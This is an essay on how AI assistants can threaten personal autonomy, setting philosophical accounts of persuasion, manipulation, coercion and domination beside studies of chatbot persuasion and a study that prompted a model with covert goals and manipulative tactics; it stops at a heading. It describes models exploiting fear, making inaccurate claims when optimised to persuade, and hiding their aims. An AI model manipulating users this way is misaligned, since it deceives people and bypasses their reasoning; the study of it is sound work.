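# Automated manipulation, coercion and domination: how AI deployment can threaten personal autonomy

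## Personal autonomy and three ways to interfere with it

Personal autonomy is a person's ability to run their life by their own values and reasons, with real options to choose from. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law" and first described cities that made their own laws. Philosophers now apply it to single decisions, to careers and marriages, and to whole lives. Autonomy overlaps with freedom, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes freedom, the ability to act without constraint, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the act are independent and authentic. A gambler with money and a casino across the street is free to bet, but whether he bets autonomously depends on where his wish to bet came from and how he regards it.

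Engineers also call a machine autonomous if it works without anyone steering it, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, call this functional autonomy and distinguish it from human autonomy, which includes judging whether a goal is worth having.

In *Automation and Utopia*, John Danaher (2019), a legal scholar and philosopher in Galway, lists five threats that automating technologies pose to human flourishing. One is that they manipulate people, dominate them and undermine their autonomy. The others are that they block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise attention and turn people into passive recipients of benefits. Danaher still wants machines to take over paid work as fast as possible, and thinks that people can limit the threats if they manage the technology with care.

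Automating technologies do things people used to do, such as welding. The ones that matter for autonomy take over deciding, advising, ranking and persuading. Chatbots hold conversations. Assistants pursue a goal on a user's behalf. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher counts any program as an assistant if it can take a target, such as finding the best restaurant nearby, and select among the options for reaching it. Ranking systems determine which posts, films or search results a person sees first. Scoring systems give a person a number, such as a credit risk score, which a lender or an employer then acts on. A single banking app may well do all of these things.

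### What autonomy requires

Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, takes three conditions of autonomy from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). First, a person needs adequate mental abilities, meaning enough rationality to form plans, see what would achieve them and carry them out. Second, the person needs an adequate range of options. Third, the person's choice, in Raz's words, "must be free from coercion and manipulation by others, he must be independent".

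Autonomy requires only modest mental abilities, which most adults who can use a phone have. Danaher expects AI tools to do little damage to these abilities, since an assistant is useful only to someone who already has goals.

A person can be independent and still lack the options that autonomy requires, as Raz's example of a man in a pit shows. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall supposes that the man fell in by bad luck. Nobody pushed or tricked him, and his mind works well, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms because he has nothing important left to decide. Wall also argues that more options do not always mean more autonomy, because some options tempt people to do things they had considered beforehand and did not want to do. The Sirens' song is his extreme case; a loan available with one tap at two in the morning would be a milder one. Deliberately closing off options, as people do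 when they marry, can also be part of running one's own life.

For Raz, independence meant freedom from coercion and manipulation. Danaher adds freedom from domination. On Raz's wording alone, a person is independent if nobody has yet coerced or manipulated them, however much power someone else holds over them. Danaher also treats all three conditions of autonomy as matters of degree. The more a person has of each, the more autonomous they are, up to a point of diminishing returns. A tool can therefore be assessed by asking whether it weakens the user's reasoning, narrows their options or compromises their independence. If the answers are mixed, someone has to judge how much each loss matters.

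In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Carina Prunkl divides the subject a second way, into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own rather than the product of outside manipulation or distortion. Agency means that the person can act on them, which requires meaningful options. Prunkl drew the distinction because AI policy documents all list autonomy as something to protect, but they protect different things. The European Commission's expert group warned against manipulation and deception, which threaten authenticity. Other guidelines call for human decision-making power, such as a passenger's control over a driverless car, which is a form of agency that a rule against covert advertising would not protect.

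Authenticity is hard to test. Prunkl uses the philosopher John Christman's criterion, under which a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. Applying it requires asking users whether they endorse their decisions, because watching what they click is not enough. But people can be wrong about their own choices. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* describes a Lund University experiment in which participants picked the face they found most attractive and the researchers then handed them a different one. Most did not notice, and explained a choice they had never made. People may well reflect better on less trivial decisions, but the result suggests that a user's sincere endorsement is weaker evidence of authenticity than Christman's test would need.

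Cavalli also argues more broadly that the ideal of a self free from outside influence is a fantasy, because bodies, parents, communities and tools shape everyone's values. Cavalli instead places autonomy on a scale from complete determination to self-determination, where a person's position shifts with their surroundings. This view is compatible with Danaher's reading of Raz. It also implies that objections to AI systems must identify particular kinds of influence or power, since influence alone is not objectionable. Many such objections concern interference, an act by another agent that changes what a person can choose or how they choose it.

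### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and domination

Suppose a woman called Lena manages her household money with an AI assistant, which pays her bills and answers her questions. The company that owns the assistant also holds the account her salary is paid into, and it earns money on every loan it sells. Lena borrows 5,000 euros from the company. Whether her decision was autonomous depends on how she came to make it.

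In the innocent case, the assistant recommends a loan to Lena because her boiler is about to fail. It shows her the interest rate, the monthly payment, the total cost and a rival lender's terms. This is persuasion, which covers any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication. It is rational persuasion because it relies on reasons and figures that Lena can check. It doesn't undermine any of Raz's conditions for autonomy, even though the assistant changed her mind and the company made a profit.

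The assistant could also manipulate Lena, which means influencing her in a way that bypasses or corrupts her reasoning instead of engaging it. Lena dreads losing her flat. She has told nobody, but her late-night questions reveal it, and the assistant's software has detected a pattern of customers like her borrowing when they are frightened. So before it displays the loan, it brings up evictions in her district, although her rent is paid and the risk is remote. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists directing someone's attention to a thing they fear, and heightening the fear, among the ordinary tactics of manipulation. Lena still has the same options. Raz held that manipulation does not change a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". She also keeps her mental abilities, in his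 minimal sense, since she can still compare two interest rates. But she has lost independence, because someone else is steering how she uses those abilities. In Prunkl's terms, the manipulation damages her authenticity. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative (bypassing reason, trickery and pressure are the main candidates), and whether some borderline cases count as manipulation depends on the answer.

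Many of those cases involve choice architecture, the way options are selected, ordered and framed. The app might list the company's own loan first, with a three-year term already ticked. This is a nudge, a change in choice architecture that steers people without removing options or changing costs much. Some order and some default are unavoidable, so their presence alone does not show that the app interferes with anyone's autonomy. But framing can affect serious decisions. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate.

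Suppose instead that the company leaves Lena's reasoning alone and tells her it will close her account unless she takes the loan by Friday. This is coercion, which means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off than a relevant baseline if they refuse. The baseline is the situation we compare a proposal with to tell whether it is a threat or an offer. Here it is the account staying open, as it would have if nobody had mentioned a loan. If the company had promised borrowers a better savings rate, refusing would have left Lena where she was, so the proposal would have been an offer. Real cases are often less clear because people dispute the baseline. Lena may reason perfectly clearly and decide to sign, but she has lost the option she wanted, which was to keep the account and owe nothing. Laitinen and Sahlgren likewise say that coercion works on a person's options, while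 manipulation works on their reasoning about those options. Coercion therefore damages two of Raz's conditions, options and independence, and it falls on the agency side of Prunkl's division. How badly it damages them depends on exit, which means leaving a service for an alternative without undue hardship. If Lena could move her salary and bills to another bank in an afternoon, the threat would have little force.

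In the final case, the company sends no message about evictions and sets no deadline. But Lena has read the terms of service, which let the company close any account at any time, without a reason or an appeal, and she has heard of this happening to other customers. She guesses that borrowers are safer than people who only keep a balance, so she takes the loan. She is subject to domination, which means that someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with her, whether or not they use it. The political philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom on this idea, and the classic example is a slave whose master happens to leave him alone. Lena's case involves no wrongful act. She borrowed because she knew the terms, but a customer who never read them is dominated too, because the company has the same power over both.

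Domination fits Prunkl's two headings less neatly than manipulation and coercion do. Lena's values are her own and her options are all formally open, but she has no assurance that they will stay open if she displeases the company. Danaher's wider notion of independence covers this lack of assurance, but Raz's narrower one does not. A reader who rejects the wider notion will therefore see the last version of the story as a misfortune, but not as an interference with Lena's autonomy.

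It may be unclear whether the assistant or the company interferes with Lena, because calling a program a manipulator seems to credit it with intentions and duties. Laitinen and Sahlgren avoid this problem by separating how a thing ought to be from who has a duty to make it so. A clock ought to show the right time, but the duty to ensure that it does falls on the people who make, sell and repair clocks. Similarly, an assistant ought to be one that does not manipulate or coerce, and the corresponding duties belong to its designers, owners and users, and to legislators. On this view, one can describe what the software does to Lena without first settling whether it is a moral agent.

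Besides influencing Lena's decision about a single loan, an assistant could gradually change what she wants. After months of suggestions, she might come to see living on credit as normal and even attractive. This could happen without any single suggestion being manipulative. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system serving them. Prunkl lists a closely related risk to authenticity, which is that people tend to adapt their preferences to whatever is on offer.

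### When the same tools help

AI can also support autonomy, and the gains are easy to see for some of Raz's conditions. Danaher had repeatedly tried and failed to keep a household budget. After the bank introduced software that sorted spending into categories and suggested savings, Danaher began putting aside more money every month. This is one person's experience, but it is plausible that the software helped by supplying information Danaher lacked and taking over work Danaher disliked. The gain could be larger for people short of money. Danaher cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir which found that they do worse on tests of reasoning and self-control because the shortage absorbs their attention. An AI assistant that relieved some of the worry might free part of that attention. Danaher presents this as a potential benefit and does not report a trial of it.

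Filtering can also support autonomy. A viewer offered ten million films in random order has no practical way to choose among them. Even a restraint can support autonomy when people impose it on themselves. Danaher finished the chapter on algorithmic outsourcing with the help of a program that blocked more distracting ones.

Getting help can sometimes leave people less skilled. In an experiment by Christof van Nimwegen and colleagues, people solved a logic puzzle about ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, some with on-screen hints about permissible moves and some without. Those with hints were faster at first, but those without eventually made fewer wrong moves and remembered better how to solve the puzzle eight months later. The technology critic Nicholas Carr takes such findings as evidence that automation weakens the mind. Danaher accepts that people can lose the particular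 skill being automated but thinks this shows little by itself, because the loss matters only if the skill was worth keeping or if other skills decline too. That seems right for budgeting, but it is less reassuring for the skill of weighing up a decision, because every other exercise of autonomy depends on it.

None of these systems is inherently harmful. Laitinen and Sahlgren reject the idea that machine recommendations inherently undermine autonomy, since a listener can ignore a song that Spotify suggests. They are concerned about contingent features such as hidden influence, opacity and loss of privacy. Danaher also judges each tool in its setting rather than giving a general verdict. He takes a useful distinction from the legal scholar Michal Gal, between algorithms that carry out a preference the user has stated and algorithms that predict what the user will want and target options accordingly.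 Those that follow a stated preference look much safer for autonomy. Even they can become less safe, because the companies behind them keep updating the software and collecting data long after a user has come to rely on it.

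## How conversation with an AI changes beliefs and actions

Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn to write replies by training on huge amounts of text. A company or campaign can make a chatbot argue for something by giving it written instructions, called a prompt, which the user does not see. The prompt sets a goal, such as winning the user's support for a ban on petrol cars, and may also set a strategy, such as citing plenty of evidence. After each message, the model processes the whole conversation so far and writes a reply that responds to the user's latest point and adds more claims in favour of the goal. If the user worries about the price of electric cars, the next reply can cover prices, grants and running costs.

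A conversational AI can respond to a person's worries, which a leaflet cannot do. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how much difference the exchange makes. Reading a 200-word argument by OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 raised some participants' agreement with a political position by 6.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Discussing the issue with the same model raised other participants' agreement by about 10.5 points.

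### What makes a model persuasive

The *Science* study consisted of three experiments with 19 language models and 707 political positions, on subjects from healthcare to immigration. The 42,357 people who took part were all adults in the UK, and many took part more than once, which is why the study reports 76,977 participants. They rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group who had not had a persuasive conversation.

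Larger models were only modestly more persuasive, although some had feared that persuasiveness would keep growing with size and so favour whoever could afford the largest models. A tenfold increase in the computation used for training added about 1.6 points. Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were apparently the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

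The team also trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a reward model, a second program that predicts how far a reply will shift the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The user had no sign that the software had rejected the others.

Training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%. In the July 2025 preprint of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that using the reward model increased the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the safeguards that large companies put on their models. The same procedure added less than a point to the effect of the most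 advanced models, which were more persuasive to begin with.

The prompt also affected how persuasive the model was. The researchers tried eight, including a basic one that only said "Be as persuasive as you can". Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Some more psychological strategies did worse than the basic prompt, including moral reframing, which ties a position to the user's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the user's views at length before making any argument.

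Personalisation had little effect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the user's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some conditions nine further details such as age, education and party. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. The result is reassuring about the kind of data that a campaign might buy. Many people have worried about tailored political messages since 2016, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claims that it could target individual voters. But the experiments did not test more intimate knowledge, such as that of Lena's assistant in the earlier example, which had learned from months of late-night questions that she was afraid of losing her flat.

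The number of factual claims in a conversation was the best predictor of persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with a rise in persuasion of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in effect between the experimental conditions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when it was prompted to give facts, compared with fewer than ten with other prompts.

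The extra claims were less reliable. The team checked 466,769 claims with a model that could search the web, after confirming on a sample that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but for that version of GPT-4o, only 62% were accurate when the prompt asked for facts, compared with 78% otherwise. The team also estimated that someone who combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training could achieve an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. With this combination, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

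The evidence suggests that the falsehoods did not cause the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind the study, suggests another explanation, which is that a model that has to keep producing facts may use up the reliable ones and fall back on weaker material.

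### AI against expert persuaders

An effect of ten points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could do in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched participants in a text chat with either a model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders ranged from online survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The human persuaders also included canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

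| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then invited the debaters back for eight hours of coaching to help them catch up with the AI. The debaters could practise against it, see how well each of their past conversations had gone, and look up what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance.

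Slowing the AI down worked much better. Before coaching, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to do it, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So the AI had won by fitting in more material, which agrees with the finding about facts in the *Science* study.

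This comparison is limited because all the conversations were written exchanges between strangers, which suits a chatbot. A doctor or an old friend, whom the listener already trusts, might be more persuasive than a champion debater.

### From opinions to actions

People can change their rating on a scale without changing what they do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which models urged participants to sign real petitions for causes including nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the welfare of mother pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

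In the larger experiment, people who had talked to a persuading model were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. In the other experiment, the difference was 12.8 points, and people who had talked to a persuading model also gave the organisation an average of eight pence more from their study bonus than the control group did.

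The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the larger experiment. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but with so few conditions, the experiments could have missed a moderate relationship. Presenting facts about the issue changed opinions most but raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of any strategy. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

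Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. This could be good for autonomy, because someone who has long opposed facial recognition but never signed anything may only need a prompt to act on a value they already hold.

But how the model supplies that prompt matters. Some strategies helped people plan when and how they would act, without trying to change their reasons for acting. Others asked them for increasingly firm commitments, or had them imagine how much they would regret doing nothing. The models also had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. These tactics depend less on the merits of the petition and are closer to those in the manipulation experiments covered in the next section.

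Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared how well AI and professional canvassers raise money. They chose Save the Children because the canvassers' firm had collected £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a control group, and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI's prompt asked for concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so information does seem able to move people to act when it concerns the act itself. But the stakes were very low, and giving away part of a survey bonus is much easier than setting up a monthly payment.

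### Outside the experiments

Most of the change in opinion wears off. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people who had talked to the AI or to human persuaders five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversation, participants had a new £1 to give away, and neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' made a detectable difference.

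A bigger obstacle is getting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot at all. The participants in all these studies had signed up for paid surveys. In the *Science* study, they could leave after two exchanges and keep their fee, and on average they stayed for seven. But they had already set time aside, unlike a voter looking at a phone on the bus. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. If one voter in a hundred accepted an invitation to chat, and each of them moved by ten points, average opinion across the electorate would move by only a tenth of a point, and most of that would fade.

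The same problem appears in the cost estimates that Simon cites. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the price of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A campaign would save roughly a quarter to a half, which is useful but not transformative. Generating the text costs very little, so most of the money presumably goes on finding people who will read it. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the same research found traditional methods easier to expand to large numbers of voters.

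A company whose assistant people already use has much less trouble getting attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and the company behind a chatbot could in principle slip its own views into those conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, comes closest to testing this. Its covert treatment would have changed the vote on a political proposal by an estimated one percentage point, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the true effect may have been zero. In a separate group, the AI openly argued against each person's existing view in a single conversation. This moved them by about half a point on a five-point scale, ten times as much as the covert treatment.

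This is one experiment, and a more forceful or longer campaign might have more effect. But the result counts against the idea that small covert nudges automatically add up. It also suggests that the laboratory results depend on people having a focused discussion of one question with a machine that openly argues about it.

The limited evidence from elections is consistent with this. Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted on the 2024 elections. However, models were weaker then, and few campaigns had worked out how to use them in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

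### Reasons that people can check

Even a large effect on beliefs would not by itself show a loss of autonomy. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, which the first section called rational persuasion. Someone who changes their mind about a housing policy after learning twenty true and relevant facts has used their own judgement with better information. On this view, it is encouraging that facts changed more opinions than moral reframing or personal data did.

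But people need time to inspect reasons. In a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, the unrestricted AI in the contest with human experts made about 37 factual claims, or roughly one every 23 seconds. Few people could check even a handful while also reading and typing.

It is also unclear why making many claims persuades people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several possible explanations, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about. In either case, the person is still responding to reasons. But people might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the arguments themselves. If so, the exchange looks like rational persuasion but works more like a trick, even if every claim is true.

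Inaccurate claims are a further problem because people mostly fail to notice them. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. Suppose Lena's assistant tells her that a rival lender charges 14% when it charges 9%. She could check the rate, but if she has no reason to doubt it, she can compare the two loans sensibly, by her own values, and still choose the one she would have rejected had she known the true rate.

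A company that selects replies only for their predicted effect on opinion will tend to produce more false claims along with the persuasion, even if nobody intends to lie, as the *Science* study found with its reward model. If the company knows this and continues, that is worse than an honest mistake, because it knowingly leaves users to reason from bad information in order to change their minds. Since audiences catch so few false claims, Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that keeping persuasive AI accurate is mainly up to its developers and the organisations that use it.

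Human persuaders mislead people too, so a fair comparison sets AI models against what a person would otherwise have read or heard. In the contest with experts, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. A voter who turns from a misleading leaflet to one of the more accurate models may well end up better informed, but would struggle to tell from the conversation alone whether the model was one of the more accurate ones.

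## When influence becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to bypass or corrupt a person's reasoning, so a chatbot's influence on someone can count as manipulation under one account but not another.

### Four accounts and one frightened borrower

The assistant plays on Lena's fear of eviction to sell her a loan. Suppose the evictions it mentions really happened, so it tells her nothing false, but her own risk is remote.

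*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Lena's case fits this definition because she sees the eviction stories but not why they are on her screen, and they exploit her dread of losing the flat. Personal data matters so much here because a company has to find a weakness before it can exploit it. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum cite journalists' findings that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure".

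Suppose the company adds a line under the stories explaining that it shows them because worried customers borrow more. Lena might laugh and close the app, in which case the influence depended on staying hidden. But fear does not always go away when someone explains it. If she lies awake and takes the loan anyway, she still seems to have been manipulated. A parent's guilt trip can likewise work on a grown-up child who recognises it.

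Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that because manipulation can be open, it should be defined by carelessness rather than hiddenness. A careless influencer wants a result and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person good reasons. The company chose the eviction stories because they sell loans, so it is careless in this sense whatever it discloses. It would be just as careless if Lena really were at risk and the stories happened to help her. This definition may be too broad. A charity that tests ten truthful leaflets and posts the one that raises the most money also chooses by results, but few people would say that it manipulates its donors. To excuse the charity, Klenk would have to point to an earlier stage at which it rejected any leaflet that gave bad reasons.

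The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that manipulation is wrong because of the mental state the manipulator tries to bring about. On his account, beliefs should be true, desires should follow a person's reasons, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make one of these faulty, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous of a faithful wife. The assistant makes Lena more afraid than her situation warrants, so Noggle would call this manipulation with or without the explanatory line. If she were three months behind with the rent, the same stories might correct her complacency and would no longer count as manipulation, which seems right.

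Pressure is harder for Noggle to explain. An assistant that asked about the loan forty times in one evening might get Lena to agree without giving her any false beliefs. Noggle replies that such pressure works through weakness of will, which is also a fault, because the person gives in against their own better judgement. This explanation applies to Lena if she still thinks the loan unwise when she signs, but it doesn't obviously apply if she has decided that stopping the requests for the evening is worth paying the interest.

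The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Eviction stories at midnight engage Lena's capacity very little, while a table of interest rates engages it a good deal. Because the test is a matter of degree, it can also rank milder features of the app, such as the three-year term that the company has already ticked. But it doesn't specify how much reflection is sufficient. Photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets are meant to disgust people, and whether they manipulate smokers depends on how much reflection we require. The test also misses some deceptions. If the assistant misstates a rival's interest rate, Lena may reflect carefully on the two loans and still pick the wrong one. Sunstein can treat the lie as a separate wrong, but Noggle's account counts it as manipulation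 because the assistant has given her a false belief.

The original story, in which the company stokes an exaggerated fear and conceals why, counts as manipulation on all four accounts. Carelessness looks like the most practical test for judging a company, because an investigator can find out what a firm optimised for without having to establish what anyone intended. Noggle's account better explains what Lena herself could complain about, since the company made her afraid of something unlikely and she borrowed 5,000 euros because of it.

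### Whether software can manipulate anyone

Noggle's manipulator tries to make another person's state faulty by the manipulator's own standards, and it is doubtful that a language model has such standards. If manipulation requires an intention, perhaps only the company can manipulate Lena, using the software as its instrument. That description fits naturally if an employee wrote a prompt about evictions. But engineers may instead have set a program to find whatever content sold the most loans, and the program may have arrived at eviction stories by trial and error. Lena would be just as frightened, although nobody at the company had thought of evictions or intended to frighten her.

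*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) proposes that a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if", an observer can judge the system by its behaviour and by what its training rewarded. Suppose an assistant that offers loans shows eviction stories to anxious customers but not to calm ones, and drops the stories once they stop leading to loans. It is then acting as if it meant to frighten people into borrowing. However, people readily see purposes where there are none, and two observers of a single conversation could easily disagree about whether it looks purposeful. The definition works better with thousands of conversations and a record of the training.

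Sunstein's test can also be applied without considering intentions, because it depends only on how an influence engages reflection. But applied that way, it does not easily distinguish manipulation from accidental influence. A television report on evictions could frighten Lena on the same night and engage her reflection just as little. If the report then affected her decision to borrow money, it would still be strange to say that the broadcaster had manipulated her.

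Klenk's account has a different problem, because a program doesn't care about anything and so might seem careless in every reply, even a clear and accurate explanation of compound interest. One solution is to apply the test to the process that selected the reply. The reward model in the *Science* study selected replies only for their predicted effect on opinion, so it took no account of reasons even when the reply it chose was true. A model whose training also rewarded accuracy and relevance would be less careless, and engineers can measure and change that difference.

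Under any of these definitions, the people who build and run a manipulative assistant still have a duty to fix it.

### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two ways in which manipulation does harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to get around someone's reasoning. The assistant does this kind of harm when it tries to exploit Lena's fear, even if she reads about the evictions, shrugs and goes to bed. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what she believes or does in a way that is bad for her.

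The distinction matters because a developer can check a model's replies for manipulative tactics before releasing it, but can't yet observe how it will affect the public. If the tactics reliably predicted success, developers could easily estimate both harms by counting them. Akbulut and colleagues measured the two harms separately to see whether they were correlated.

Nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India covered public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turned over a set of information cards, and gave their opinion again. Both the model and the cards favoured one side.

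Two kinds of prompt each gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. One also included instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. The other did not call for manipulation and included instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

In the policy studies, people discussed questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (£3 in the UK). In finance, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake a £1 bonus on their strategy. In health, they compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One was presented as more effective and the other as less risky, and participants could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and recipient organisations.

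To measure process harm, the researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and maligning an outside group. It flagged at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when the tested model had only a covert goal. The researchers also simulated conversations in which a language model played the participant. In these, 22.3% of replies contained a cue when the tested model had only a covert goal, compared with 1.9% when its task was to help with the decision. A covert goal alone therefore seems to lead to some manipulation.

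These percentages depend on the judging model, which was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with ordinary human raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set. People can disagree about whether a sentence is frightening or merely frank, so the gap between the two prompts is more informative than either percentage alone.

### What the manipulation achieved

The table shows how many participants moved in the direction the cards or the model promoted, and how many acted afterwards. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the opposite side. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

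| Outcome | Information cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
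| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |

In the policy domain, asking the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with manipulative cues but did not significantly change any outcome. The study could have missed a difference of a few points, but not a large one.

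The model did best in finance, where both versions far outperformed the cards. Not all of this lead can be attributed to manipulation, because chatting with a model already changes opinions more than reading does, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may also have helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. Telling the model to manipulate significantly raised only one finance measure, the share of people who put even more money into the fund they already preferred.

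The health results were mostly null, and one was in the opposite direction: people who talked to the model with only a covert goal were less likely to strengthen their preference than people who read the cards. The version told to manipulate got more people to change sides than the cards did, and it had a larger effect than the covert-goal version on both measures of belief. Neither version had a detectable effect on what people did.

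This may be partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. They were written as focus group reviews, with lines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", while the finance cards summarised analysts' views. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. A company could probably fix these faults, so the weak results are not good evidence that people resist manipulation about their health.

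Results also varied by country, so a test on British volunteers would not have predicted how people in India responded. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more likely to sign up or pay, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs.

### Why counting cues does not predict success

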